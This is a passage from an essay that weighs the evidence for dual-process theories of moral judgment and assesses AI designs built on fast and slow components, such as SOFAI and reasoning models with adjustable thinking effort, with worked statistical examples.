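- Perhaps intuition and deliberation both run all the time. Then people would waste effort on easy questions, and the fast process would have to wait for the slow one or else answer without knowing whether they agree.
- Perhaps people never start deliberating unless something outside them prompts it or no intuition comes to mind. This is coherent, but it doesn't explain how anyone overcomes a strong intuition unprompted.

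The hybrid model avoids the problem because both answers are already there to compare. But the argument only works against theorists who think a conflict between two answers starts deliberation. A person might start deliberating because a case feels strange, or because they have been wrong about similar cases, without having a second answer. So the sequence claim isn't incoherent, although anyone who defends it should say what prompts the second step.

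Another possible defence is that both responses come to mind quickly, but people need to deliberate before they choose the utilitarian one. In a commentary on De Neys's paper, Aliya Dewey argues that this kind of claim about selecting a response is at least coherent. But the defence doesn't fit the two-response results well, because people in those studies selected the utilitarian response before the deadline.

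### Theories with one process

In the hybrid model people still both intuit and deliberate. Some psychologists think that a single process is enough.

Dale Cohen and Minwoo Ahn proposed one such theory in *A Subjective Utilitarian Theory of Moral Judgment* (2016). They think people save whichever side has more value to them personally, and find the choice hard only when the two values are close. They estimated how much people valued 104 items, and then used the overlap between those values to predict judgments about which item to save. The predictions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in choices and response times. (Cohen is also the co-author of the critique with Quinlan, so he has a theory of his own to promote.)

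Predicting choices and response times from values measured beforehand is impressive. But the same lives are at stake in the footbridge and switch cases, so a theory that compares only the values of lives predicts the same answer to both. To explain why people judge the cases differently, the theory also has to assign a negative value to pushing and explain where that value comes from. Greene would say it comes from an emotional process.

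Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality does better on this point. They argue that people judge an act by how closely it matches a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. Pushing a man to his death matches the template better than diverting a trolley, so one kind of comparison could explain both answers. But Schein and Gray were mainly arguing against the view that the mind has separate mechanisms for harm, purity, loyalty and so on. Someone could accept their template and still think people apply it in two ways, one quick and one slow.

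In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer challenge the distinction between intuition and deliberation itself. They argue that both kinds of judgment apply rules, and often the same rules. For example, "don't kill" might come to you instantly or after an hour's thought. They say psychologists need to explain how people select a rule, which depends on the task, what they remember and how much mental capacity they have to spare. They also deny that deliberate judgments are generally more accurate than intuitive ones.

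Other critics offer no rival theory but think the case for two systems is weak. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argue that theorists define the two systems too loosely for anyone to test whether they exist. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh object to how theorists bundle features together. A mental process can be conscious or unconscious, intended or unintended, effortless or demanding, and controllable or not, which makes 16 possible combinations. Dual-process theorists usually talk as if only two of them mattered. Skilled typing fits neither, because the typist intends to type a word but does it with little effort, unaware of which finger goes where.

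This is a good reason not to assume that a quick moral judgment must also be unconscious, effortless and beyond the person's control. It is a weaker objection to Butterfill's version of the two-process claim, which could be true even if neither process had the full list of features.

### How one process can look like two

Psychologists often model quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a marker starts midway between two boundaries, one for each option. It drifts towards the option the person favours, but random noise jolts it back and forth. The person chooses an option when the marker reaches that option's boundary. The more strongly the person favours one option, the faster the marker drifts towards it.

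With *a* as the distance between the boundaries, *v* as the drift and the noise set to 1, the standard results are:

Chance of choosing the favoured option = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

Average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

If *a* is 2, a person facing an easy case with a drift of 1.0 chooses the favoured option 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. In a hard case with a drift of 0.1, the figures are 55 per cent and 1.00. The hard case takes about 30 per cent longer because the same process has weaker evidence to work with, without a second system intervening.

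The model can even reproduce the pattern that the sequence claim predicts. Suppose the marker starts a quarter of the way from the "don't push" boundary to the "push" boundary and drifts towards "push" at 0.5. It ends at "push" about 46 per cent of the time. Those decisions take 1.17 time units on average, compared with 0.53 for "don't push". A psychologist who saw these data might well conclude that people have a quick deontological intuition and that some of them slowly overcome it. A short deadline would also cut off a larger share of the utilitarian answers than of the deontological ones, as the dual-process theory predicts.

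A difference in speed is poor evidence for two processes. A single process can also explain the confidence gaps that Białek and De Neys found. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five will think it even more clearly wrong to kill five to save one, so a single process that compares the options would make them more confident in the second judgment.

A defender of two processes could reply that something has to set the starting point and the drift, and that an emotional process might set one and a reasoning process the other. This is a fair reply because the model doesn't specify where its inputs come from, but the evidence for two processes would then have to come from something other than response times.

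### The theory Greene still defends

Greene looks for that evidence in patients with brain damage. In his reply to De Neys, he accepts that the utilitarian response may be no slower than the deontological one, and that both come to mind quickly and then need reconciling. That means giving up the claim that one response comes before the other, at least for these dilemmas.

He keeps the two-process claim but revises the pairing claim. He now says that the deontological response comes from a feeling about the act itself, such as an aversion to pushing somebody, and that the utilitarian response comes from representing the act's expected consequences and how good or bad they would be. He takes this contrast from the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who borrowed it from research on how animals and machines learn. In that research, a model-free learner repeats whatever has worked before, while a model-based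 learner works out what each action would lead to.

On Greene's revised view, people can quickly see that five deaths are worse than one, so the utilitarian response need not take much deliberation. Greene still calls the deontological response more intuitive, because people often can't say why pushing someone feels worse than hitting a switch. But he now distinguishes the two responses as emotional and rational, rather than as fast and slow. A designer who cites Greene for a fast deontological component and a slow utilitarian one is therefore citing the original version of his theory.

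Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, make many more utilitarian judgments than other people. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagination, make more deontological ones, though Greene notes that at least one study seems to conflict with this. He also calls a study by Patil and colleagues compelling evidence that utilitarian judgment is model-based, but "compelling" seems too strong for a set of correlations.

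The patient studies are much better evidence than response times, because damage in different places shifts answers in opposite directions. But one decision process with two inputs could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in the earlier drift-diffusion model, with a midway start and boundaries 2 apart, the lives at stake pull the marker towards "push" with a strength of 0.6, and aversion to pushing pulls it the other way with a strength of 1.1. The net drift is −0.5, and the person pushes 27 per cent of the time. Brain damage that halves the aversion raises that to about 52 per cent, while damage that halves the pull of the lives lowers it to 17 per cent.

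Whether to call this one process or two is partly a matter of taste. A shower with a single mixer tap runs cold if you block the hot pipe and hot if you block the cold one, but you could describe it as having two water supplies or as one shower.

### Does the theory need separate modules?

Bammel (2024) raises a related objection in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that parts of the mind are modules, each doing a specialized job in its own area of the brain, using only the information available to it. Bammel thinks that Greene's theory depends on this view, and that Greene takes it for granted when he uses the patient studies.

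Neuroscientists call a result like Greene's a double dissociation, in which damage to one area affects one ability and spares another, while damage to a different area does the reverse. Bammel accepts that the patient studies identify two causes that push moral judgments in opposite directions. The studies don't show that each kind of judgment comes from its own independent module, unless we assume that every ability has a single cause in a single place. Each kind may depend on dozens of interacting processes. The studies show that at least one of these differs between the two kinds, but the rest might be largely the same.

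Bammel contrasts modules with a view based on dynamical systems theory, in which brain areas join different temporary networks as the task changes. If this view is correct, no two parts of the brain are fully independent. Bammel argues that Greene's original theory would then be false, but doesn't claim to have shown that the view is correct. A looser theory, in which the two kinds of judgment draw on overlapping networks to different degrees, might be compatible with this view.

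The point about double dissociations is sound. It is less clear that Greene needs modules as strict as Fodor's. In a footnote to his 2014 article, which Bammel quotes, Greene does say that distinct neural systems in distinct locations typically do the two kinds of processing. But he also says that the core difference is in the type of processing, and that a computer could run a dual-process psychology on "a single processing system occupying a single physical location". If he is right about that, two processes don't require separate places in the brain.

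That footnote also matters to engineers, because even if Greene's theory is true, a machine modelled on it doesn't need two separate components. A single model that uses more computation on some cases than others might be enough.

### What evidence would decide it?

Researchers have tested the sequence claim by tracking people's decisions as they form, having them move a mouse from the middle of the screen to "yes" or "no" in the upper corners. If deliberation corrects a deontological intuition, people who end at the utilitarian answer should veer towards the deontological one first, and people who end at the deontological answer should go fairly straight. Białek and De Neys describe a 2013 study by Gregory Koop in which dilemmas with a conflict made the paths more curved, but by the same amount for both groups. Together with the two-response studies, this is good evidence against the sequence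 claim as a general account of sacrificial dilemmas.

Telling one process from two is much harder. A fair test would need precise versions of both kinds of theory that predict in advance both people's answers and the full spread of their response times. Researchers would measure how much each person values the lives at stake, as Cohen and Ahn did, and also how much each person dislikes the act. Then they would change something that should affect only one of the supposed processes. Nobody seems to have run such a test on dilemmas like the footbridge case.

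Even that might not be enough, because a single process with two inputs can produce many of the same results as two processes. De Neys argued in *On Dual and Single Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that there is no good evidence to settle the question, and that settling it would teach psychologists little about how people think. His objections to fast-and-slow theories apply equally to single-process and dual-process theories. Bammel also doubts that data alone can settle the dispute over modules, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a good explanation.

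*Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, from Butterfill's lecture notes, compares the Bago and De Neys results with those of a 2017 study that used the CNI model. Both sets of results conflict with the evidence for a dual-process theory, but they also seem to conflict with each other, and it is hard to find a view on which all of the results can be taken at face value.

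How much this weakens the two-process claim depends on how strong the claim is meant to be. On Butterfill's weak definition, the patient studies make it fairly plausible, since the two kinds of answer seem to depend on at least partly different conditions. If it means two self-contained systems, one fast and one slow, the evidence is poor, and Greene himself no longer defends the part about speed. A designer could reasonably cite the weak version as a reason to represent both the act and its consequences, but not as a reason to put either first.

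## Testing a design that borrows only the division of labour

Some designers borrow only one thing from psychology, a division of labour between a quick part, a slow part and a controller. They can run the machine to find out whether this arrangement works, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how many processes people use. SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is a good example because its developers, at IBM Research and several universities, have published detailed results.

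SOFAI is inspired by Kahneman rather than Greene, so neither of its parts is supposed to be utilitarian or deontological. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) wrote that their design choices are "not intended to mimic what happens in the human brain" at the physiological level, but that they do aim to simulate how fast and slow thinking interact when people make decisions. In Marr's terms, they hope for some likeness in procedure but claim none in hardware. IBM's article for a wider audience, *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, is less cautious and describes a design that "mirrors how people think". *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) reports that SOFAI's routes across a grid resemble human ones. These claims about SOFAI's likeness to people need their own tests, but SOFAI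 could perform well even if they were false.

### How SOFAI handles a problem

In the version with the fullest results, SOFAI crosses a grid one square at a time, towards a goal whose position it doesn't know. For each move, it goes through these steps:

1. The fast solver proposes the move that has worked best in the past, along with its confidence in that move.
2. The controller works out how much to trust the fast solver. Trust is either that confidence or the share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no rules, whichever is lower.
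3. If the route is going about as well as usual and trust is higher than a setting called risk aversion, the controller accepts the move.
4. Otherwise, the controller checks whether there is time to run the slow solver. If there isn't, it accepts the move anyway.
5. If there is time, the controller estimates how much better the slow solver's move would be, and calls the slow solver if the gain is at least as large as the cost. The cost is the time the slow solver should need, divided by the time left.

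Suppose the fast solver is 90 per cent confident, but 30 per cent of its past moves broke a rule. Trust is then 0.7. If risk aversion is 0.5 and the route is going well, the move stands. If risk aversion is 0.8, the controller checks whether to run the slow solver. The slow solver needs 50 of the remaining 500 milliseconds, a fraction of 0.1, so it runs if the expected gain, on a comparable scale, is at least 0.1. At the maximum risk aversion of 1, trust cannot exceed the setting, so the controller always makes this check.

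SOFAI also learns from experience. It stores every move and its result, and the fast solver draws on this record, including the slow solver's moves. Periodically, the controller replans some recent routes using only the slow solver. If the new routes are better, it calls the slow solver more readily from then on.

SOFAI doesn't depend on the reliability claim, because its developers don't assume that the slow solver always gives better answers. In the 2021 paper, Bergamaschi Ganapini notes that people usually handle some tasks, such as perception, with fast thinking, and allows that SOFAI's fast solvers may also handle some tasks better than the slow one.

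### Results on the grids

The team tested SOFAI on ten random grids, with 500 routes on each. Every grid had 18 squares to avoid and four forbidden kinds of move. Breaking a rule cost 50 points and each move cost 4, while reaching the goal earned 10. These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (points) | −622 (891) | −208 (437) | −156 (283) |
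| Time (milliseconds) | 26 (110) | 236 (338) | 100 (239) |
| Length (moves) | 21.6 (33.3) | 11.5 (16.3) | 16.3 (27.8) |

The combined system earned the best reward and took less than half as long as the slow solver. But the fast solver alone was quicker still, and the slow solver alone found shorter routes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, a magazine article by the same team, presents these figures but wrongly describes SOFAI as better than either solver alone on all three criteria.

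Individual routes varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages, but the averages can still be meaningful. If all 5,000 routes were independent, SOFAI's 52-point lead over the slow solver would be about seven standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. But the routes aren't independent, because they come from only ten grids and SOFAI learns from one route to the next. The table also doesn't show whether SOFAI won on most of the grids or won heavily on a few.

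SOFAI did better still with a fast solver that made a quarter of its moves at random, which helped it escape loops. That version scored −122 in 70 milliseconds with 9.4 moves, beating the slow solver on all three measures.

The risk-aversion setting also worked as intended. With the same partly random fast solver, raising the setting from 0 to 1 cut the average number of broken rules per route from 1.75 to 0.94. The slow solver's share of moves rose from 22 to 34 per cent.

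In further experiments in the paper's appendix, SOFAI kept its advantage in speed but not in reward. On grids with four forbidden kinds of move, the slow solver alone scored −158, while the best combined version scored −196. With three forbidden kinds, the best combined version and the slow solver scored almost the same, at −38 and −40, but the combined version took 12 milliseconds and the slow solver took 63.

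Even the appendix's ranking depends on the scoring. One of the combined versions with four forbidden moves broke only 0.24 rules per route, compared with 2.62 for the slow solver, but it took 47 moves instead of 10 and scored −206. If the penalty for breaking a rule had been a little over 70 points instead of 50, this version would have come out ahead with the same routes. Anyone who scored a moral machine this way would have to justify the penalties.

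The comparison with the fast solver is not quite fair either. The slow solver starts with estimates of how good each move is, which a learning algorithm computed beforehand on the same grids, with and without the rules. The fast solver has to build up its own experience. Some of the combined system's lead over the fast solver may therefore come from this head start, and the reported times don't include the preparation.

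More importantly, crossing a grid is not a moral task. Nobody gets hurt, and everyone knows how success is scored. The developers do suggest that a controller like theirs could help machines act on values rather than impulses, and they give the example of someone resisting a large piece of cake. The magazine article mentions aligning language models with human values only under future work.

### When a fast part saves time

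The magazine article also describes a version of SOFAI that plans sequences of actions, such as moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It used a language model as the fast solver and a conventional planning program called LPG as the slow one. SOFAI and LPG alone both solved every problem, but SOFAI took 2.4 seconds on average and LPG took 0.7. SOFAI was slower but found the shortest possible plan more often, 76 per cent of the time against 46, which is the reverse of what one might expect from adding a fast solver.

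Some arithmetic shows when a fast part saves time. Call its average running time *f* and the share of cases in which the controller accepts its answer *p*. Let *s* be the average time that the slow part would have taken on those accepted cases. The fast part runs on every case but saves the slow part's time only on the accepted ones. Ignoring the controller's own running time, the arrangement is quicker than the slow part alone only if

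*f* < *p* × *s*.

The accepted cases are often easy ones that the slow part would also have solved quickly, so an estimate based on the slow part's average time across all cases can overstate the saving.

In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) tested a SOFAI-style system that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, and a slower planner takes over if that path hits something or misses the goal. They tried two versions of the slower planner. One optimizes several steps ahead, and the other, which needs less computation, only adjusts the next step to avoid a collision.

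With the slower planner, the combined system succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the courses, compared with 84.8 per cent for the planner alone, and the average time fell from 5.7 to 5.0 seconds. With the faster planner, success rose from 82.0 to 84.1 per cent, but the average time rose from 0.66 to 0.98 seconds. On courses with a few large obstacles, the faster planner took about 0.12 seconds by itself and the neural network took 0.11, so the network could save almost no time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends mainly on the difference in running time between the two parts.

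Even with the computationally demanding planner, where there was a gain, the combined system produced lower-quality paths, and its slowest cases took longer because a hard case has to go through both parts. One run in ten took more than 8.1 seconds, against 7.1 for the planner alone. This delay matters for a moral machine if the hard cases are also the urgent ones. If the pill robot has all evening to decide whether to phone the daughter, saving a few seconds is no reason to give it a fast part.

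### A version built from language models

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SOFAI from language models. The fast solver is a small model that answers straight away, and the slow solver is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The controller checks each fast answer and, if it is wrong, returns it to the fast solver with feedback on the errors for another try, up to 15 times. If the fast solver still hasn't succeeded, or has stopped improving, the controller calls the slow solver.

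This system repaired 70 per cent of a set of faulty Python programs and 73 per cent of a set in C++, while the slow model alone repaired 37 and 40 per cent. The other task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system succeeded 42 per cent of the time and the slow model alone 2 per cent.

The slow model had only one try, however, and no feedback. If each try at a Python program were an independent 37 per cent chance, three tries with a checker would repair

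1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75 per cent

of them, more than the whole combined system did. Fifteen independent tries at the colouring task would raise 2 per cent only to 26, so the number of tries may not be the whole explanation there. Real tries aren't independent, and feedback could make the later ones better or worse than this. The fair comparison would give the slow model the same feedback and the same number of tries.

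In one set of comparisons, both solvers used the same network, IBM's Granite 3.3, with its thinking mode off for the fast solver and on for the slow one. Repeated tries with feedback still beat a single try with thinking. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the checker. A designer could add a checker to a single model without relying on any theory of the mind.

A moral version would have trouble checking its answers. Khandelwal and colleagues could run each repaired program on hidden tests and count how many links in a network joined points of the same colour. No such test can settle whether the pill robot should break a confidence. A designer could have another model judge the answers, but the system would then inherit that model's mistakes.

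These experiments also suggest that a slow part shouldn't always start from the fast part's answer. Showing the slow model earlier failed attempts helped it repair programs but made it worse at colouring networks. Yan and colleagues found that starting the slow planner from the rejected path lowered overall success from 85.1 to 83.6 per cent. So even if people deliberate by correcting their first answer, a machine may do better by starting afresh.

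### The tests a moral version needs

A designer who builds a SOFAI-style pill robot can't rely on results from grids and computer programs. The designer needs to test the robot in three ways, all on moral cases.

The designer should run the fast part, the slow part and the combined system on the same cases, and report both the average results and how much they vary. The designer should also test the controller. If it calls the slow part in 30 per cent of cases, the designer can replace it with a random choice that calls the slow part at the same rate. If the robot does just as well, the controller isn't detecting which cases need the slow part.

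The combined system should be compared with a single model given the same computing budget, counting every attempt, every check and the computation used by the controller. Otherwise the combined system may do better just because it uses more computation.

**Moral cases unlike the training set.** Suppose an ethics panel agrees on the answers to 100 cases set in homes, similar to the robot's training cases, and 100 set in hospitals, which are new to the robot. The fast part gets 90 of the home cases right and has low confidence in 8 of its 10 mistakes. If the slow part corrects those 8, the robot gets 98 right. On the hospital cases, the fast part gets 60 right but has low confidence in only 10 of its 40 mistakes, so the robot gets at most 70 right. If the slow part alone would have got 85 right, the controller has made the robot get at least 15 more cases wrong, which a test on the home cases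 alone would not show.

SOFAI's developers have acknowledged this kind of problem. Their 2021 design assumes the system has enough experience of "exactly the same problem" to predict how well each solver will do. A controller that relies on this experience would have the least evidence about unfamiliar problems, the ones Greene thinks call for deliberation.

Good results on all these tests would support using two parts. They wouldn't settle which part's moral verdict to follow when the two conflict, because that also depends on what counts as a better answer.

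### Reasoning models that vary their effort

The equal-budget test is now fairly easy to run because many language models can think for a longer or shorter time within a single network. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) treats fast and slow as operating modes of one architecture rather than as separate systems. Such a design fits single-process theories in psychology better than a machine with two separate parts does.

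Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five such models, both with thinking on and with it off or at its minimum. Each model's network stayed the same, so any systematic change came from the setting. Thinking changed the yes-or-no verdict on only 1 to 9 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. Even this may overstate the effect, because some models changed their answers on up to 7 scenarios when Madur repeated a question with the same setting.

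The models also had to label each answer with the ethical theory it reflected. Thinking changed the label more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, but in no consistent direction. One model moved slightly towards utilitarian labels and three were stable, so a designer can't assume that more thinking makes a model more utilitarian.

Thinking may help most where the models disagree. On 21 scenarios that divided them, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of analyses, and the models can agree on a wrong answer.

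Models differ widely in how much they reason with "thinking on". In Madur's experiment, one model used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason about a scenario, and another used 2,639. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one model on a low-effort setting used no reasoning tokens in 99 per cent of its answers. A designer who compares a two-part system with a single model therefore has to measure how much reasoning each of them did, rather than how much the settings allowed. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) points out that a token count is itself only a rough measure of computation.

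*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment with a better control. Two small models sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. Before choosing an action, they had up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Reasoning brought their choices closer to their own judgment than restating did, so the benefit didn't come just from producing more text. But one of the models finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 per cent of the time. Also, acting on its own judgment is good only if a model's judgment is sound.

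The published SOFAI results don't include this kind of moral comparison. Until someone runs one, designers have little evidence that two separate parts would make better moral decisions than one model that uses more computation on some cases than others.

### When the psychology stops mattering

Farah and George are deciding whether to buy a two-part machine. Farah believes the dual-process theory and expects the machine to succeed on 80 per cent of cases. George thinks the theory is false and expects 20 per cent. Both are about as confident as if they had already seen the machine handle ten cases. A Beta(8, 2) distribution represents Farah's opinion, as if she had seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and a Beta(2, 8) distribution represents George's.

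After *s* successes in *n* tests, someone who started with Beta(*a*, *b*) should expect a success rate of

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

| Test results | Farah expects | George expects |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 150 successes in 200 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

After *n* tests, the gap between their expectations is 6 / (10 + *n*), so it keeps shrinking however strongly they disagree about Greene. After ten tests the gap is still 0.3, and a new study of the trolley cases might reasonably change what they expect. By 200 tests it has fallen to about 0.03, although they have learned nothing new about people.

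This works only if the tests resemble the machine's real use. Suppose all 200 tests were on grids, and Farah and George think each provides a twentieth as much evidence about moral cases as a real moral test would. The 200 tests then count as 10, with 7.5 successes. Farah expects a success rate of about 0.78 and George about 0.48, so their estimates are as far apart as they were after ten relevant tests. If they think grid tests provide no evidence about moral cases, their estimates return to 0.80 and 0.20.

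A designer in that position would do better to test the machine on 200 moral cases of the kind it will face than to rely on the psychology, even though the psychology is one of the few arguments left.

### Names that promise too much

People can easily overrate a machine because of what its parts are called. McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, explains that one of the mistakes McDermott ridiculed is naming part of a program after what its author hopes it will do, such as "understand", instead of what it does.

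Calling a model trained on other people's verdicts "intuition" is wishful, because the word suggests that the model has something like a person's feel for a situation, built up over years of living with others. "Deliberation" suggests that a component weighs reasons, when it may only check a list of rules. Someone who hears that a robot "deliberates about its moral intuitions" could easily believe that tests have shown it has both abilities.

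SOFAI's vocabulary has the same problem. Its developers use "reflection" to mean replanning old routes and comparing the scores, and their evidence of "cognitive control" is that raising one setting makes SOFAI use the slow solver more and break fewer rules. On the grids, the slow solver alternates between safety and speed, adding up the advantages of each move until one move's total reaches a threshold. This method is related to the single-process drift-diffusion model. It is a good way to choose a move, but it is "System 2" only because the developers call it that.

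*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of older and newer designs, suggests a remedy. It treats architecture names as too coarse and describes each mechanism by the information it uses, what triggers it, what it does, what changes as a result and what the system learns. Described this way, SOFAI's controller uses a proposed move, a confidence score, past results and the time left. If trust is low or the route is poor, the controller compares costs and benefits. It may then call the slow solver, whose move replaces the first one, and the system stores the result for next time.

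A buyer can do the same with a sales pitch, for example by rewriting "The robot's moral intuition flags hard cases for deliberation" as "a model trained on 10,000 verdicts sends cases to a rule checker when its confidence is below 80 per cent". The second version is less impressive, but it lets the buyer ask whose verdicts they were, who wrote the rules, and how often the model is wrong with high confidence.

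## Testing a design that claims to judge as people do

The claim that a robot judges as people do could mean that it gives the answers people give, that it reaches them the way people do, or that people will understand and trust it. Any of these could be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

To check the answers, a designer gives the machine and a sample of people the same cases, including kinds of case absent from the machine's training data. Disagreement among people complicates the comparison. Suppose 90 per cent of people say yes to one case, 60 per cent to another and 30 per cent to a third. A machine that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 90, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent on average. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 64 per cent of the time on average, so a machine can agree with people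 more often than they agree with each other just by giving the majority's answer.

How people reach their answers is harder to check, because different processes can lead to the same answer. The designer needs to compare things that depend on the process, such as which cases take longest, which mistakes occur and what makes an answer change. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* recommends writing down several models that make different assumptions about how people decide, then testing how well each accounts for all of their choices and their brain activity.

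A model can fit people's choices well without showing differences in how they made them. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* describes an experiment in which people made both moral choices and choices about what they saw. The researchers tried four versions of the drift-diffusion model, and the same version fitted both kinds of choice best, even though the brain activity differed. A machine built on that model could match people's choices and response times, and we still wouldn't know how much else it had in common with them.

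### When people accept queue-jumping

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide when someone may break a rule, so that a machine could learn to do the same. Their example was the rule against jumping a queue.

Of the 407 people recruited online, 301 passed an attention check and were kept in the study. Each participant read about a queue in one place: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one deli scenario, a customer who has dropped his soup spoon wants to ask the cashier for another without waiting in line. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or a customer just wants another soda. Participants answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable.

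They also rated how likely the situation was to arise and how the queue-jumping would affect the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and everyone in the queue combined. They also judged how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Asking "what if everyone did that?" is called universalization. Awad and colleagues treat it as a form of contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules everyone could agree to.

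They then put the variables into a network that links the situation, its estimated effects and the verdict. It has two routes:

```
FAST   situation -----------------------> verdict
SLOW   situation -> estimated effects --> verdict
```

Someone thinking fast sees that this is an airport and says no, while someone thinking slowly first works out who would be worse off and by how much. This differs from Greene's theory, because slow thinking here includes asking what everyone could agree to as well as adding up harms and benefits. People use it to decide when to override a rule.

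In the study, the share of people who accepted queue-jumping varied gradually across scenarios instead of falling into the two clear groups that a simple rule would produce. People who expected worse effects were less likely to accept it, and answers to the universalization question correlated most strongly with their verdicts. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence. Judgments about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ significantly from each other.

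Awad and colleagues say they want to predict the share of people who accept each case. But their results are correlations and tests of which variables depend on which, and they don't report how accurately the network predicts anyone's verdict. A designer who wanted to use the network would have to measure its accuracy first. A demanding test would be to fit it to answers about the deli and the bathroom and see how well it predicted answers about the airport.

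### What the study shows without fast and slow thinking

The study didn't make participants hurry, wait or remember a pattern of dots, and its findings don't depend on response times. All the regularities would therefore hold even if dual-process theory were false. But the paper would lose its support for concluding that people follow rules rigidly because of fast thinking and make exceptions because of slow thinking.

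The evidence for the fast route is that the place seemed to affect verdicts directly. But the reasons for queue-jumping also differed between places. Being about to miss a flight, for example, was a reason only at the airport. The place affected some of the ratings too, so it could have influenced the verdicts through them. To find a direct effect, the researchers would need to compare people who gave the same ratings in different places. Even a direct effect might not be fast. In the paper's example, John never lets anyone jump the queue at an airport for security reasons, and he could have thought about those reasons for a long time.

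The evidence for the slow route is the correlation with universalization. Awad and colleagues think universalization is probably a System 2 process because it takes a lot of information and effort, but acknowledge that this needs more research. The correlation doesn't show how long people thought, or even that they considered the question before reaching a verdict. They may have disapproved of the queue-jumper first and then rated the effects to match.

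Awad and colleagues had half the participants rate the effects before giving their verdicts and the other half rate them afterwards. If thinking about effects leads people to make exceptions, rating them first might have changed some verdicts, but the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already evaluated the effects privately, but it is also possible that the evaluation had no influence. With only about 50 people per scenario in each order, the study would often have missed a difference of less than about 28 percentage points.

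They also take the gradual variation as a hint that people weren't using a simple rule. But each person answered only yes or no, and a group can vary gradually even if every member follows a rule. Suppose everyone believes you must queue for the main service and nothing else. If 60 per cent think the deli's main service is selling food, and 40 per cent think it is anything the cashier does, then 60 per cent will let the customer have his spoon, and nobody will have weighed any costs or benefits. (Awad and colleagues do mention that people may interpret "main service" differently.)

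The label "consequentialist" is also doubtful. A consequentialist would count the benefit to the queue-jumper, who often has the most at stake, but the participants apparently didn't. A machine designed to match the participants should therefore ignore that benefit, even though a consequentialist machine should count it.

### A model built to work like a person

Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, went further and tried to model the processing itself. They compared computer models of an existing theory, in which emotion conflicts with reason much as in Greene's original account, and their own theory, which starts from people's motives. They fitted their model to the data originally used to support the conflict theory, and to a wider range of findings, and concluded that it describes human moral judgment more accurately.

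If they are right, those original data are not good evidence for a conflict between emotion and reason, because a different theory explains them at least as well. But a theorist can reject that conflict and still accept that there are two kinds of process. *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* (Sun, 2013), for example, reviews models of moral judgment built on Clarion, a general model of the mind that contains both implicit and explicit processes.

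Bretz and Sun argue that psychologists need more detailed models. Detail has a cost, though, because a model with more adjustable parts can fit almost any data, including the noise. One common correction is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* is the number of observations and *L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. Suppose a simple model with 3 parameters has ln *L* = −120 on 200 judgments, and a detailed one with 8 has ln *L* = −112. The detailed model fits better, but its BIC is 266 and the simple model's is 256, so the simple one wins.

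Fitting more kinds of data counts in a model's favour if the same settings work for all of them. If the modeller adjusts the settings for each experiment, the model may have learned each experiment separately. A designer who wants to call a machine human-like on this basis should fix the settings, test the machine on an experiment not used to build it, and compare it with a rival that works differently.

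### Benchmarks that take the theory for granted

Researchers who evaluate machines often use dual-process theory to explain their results. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* treats the pairing claim as established and cites Greene's 2008 cognitive load experiment as support, but load in that experiment slowed utilitarian answers without making them less common.

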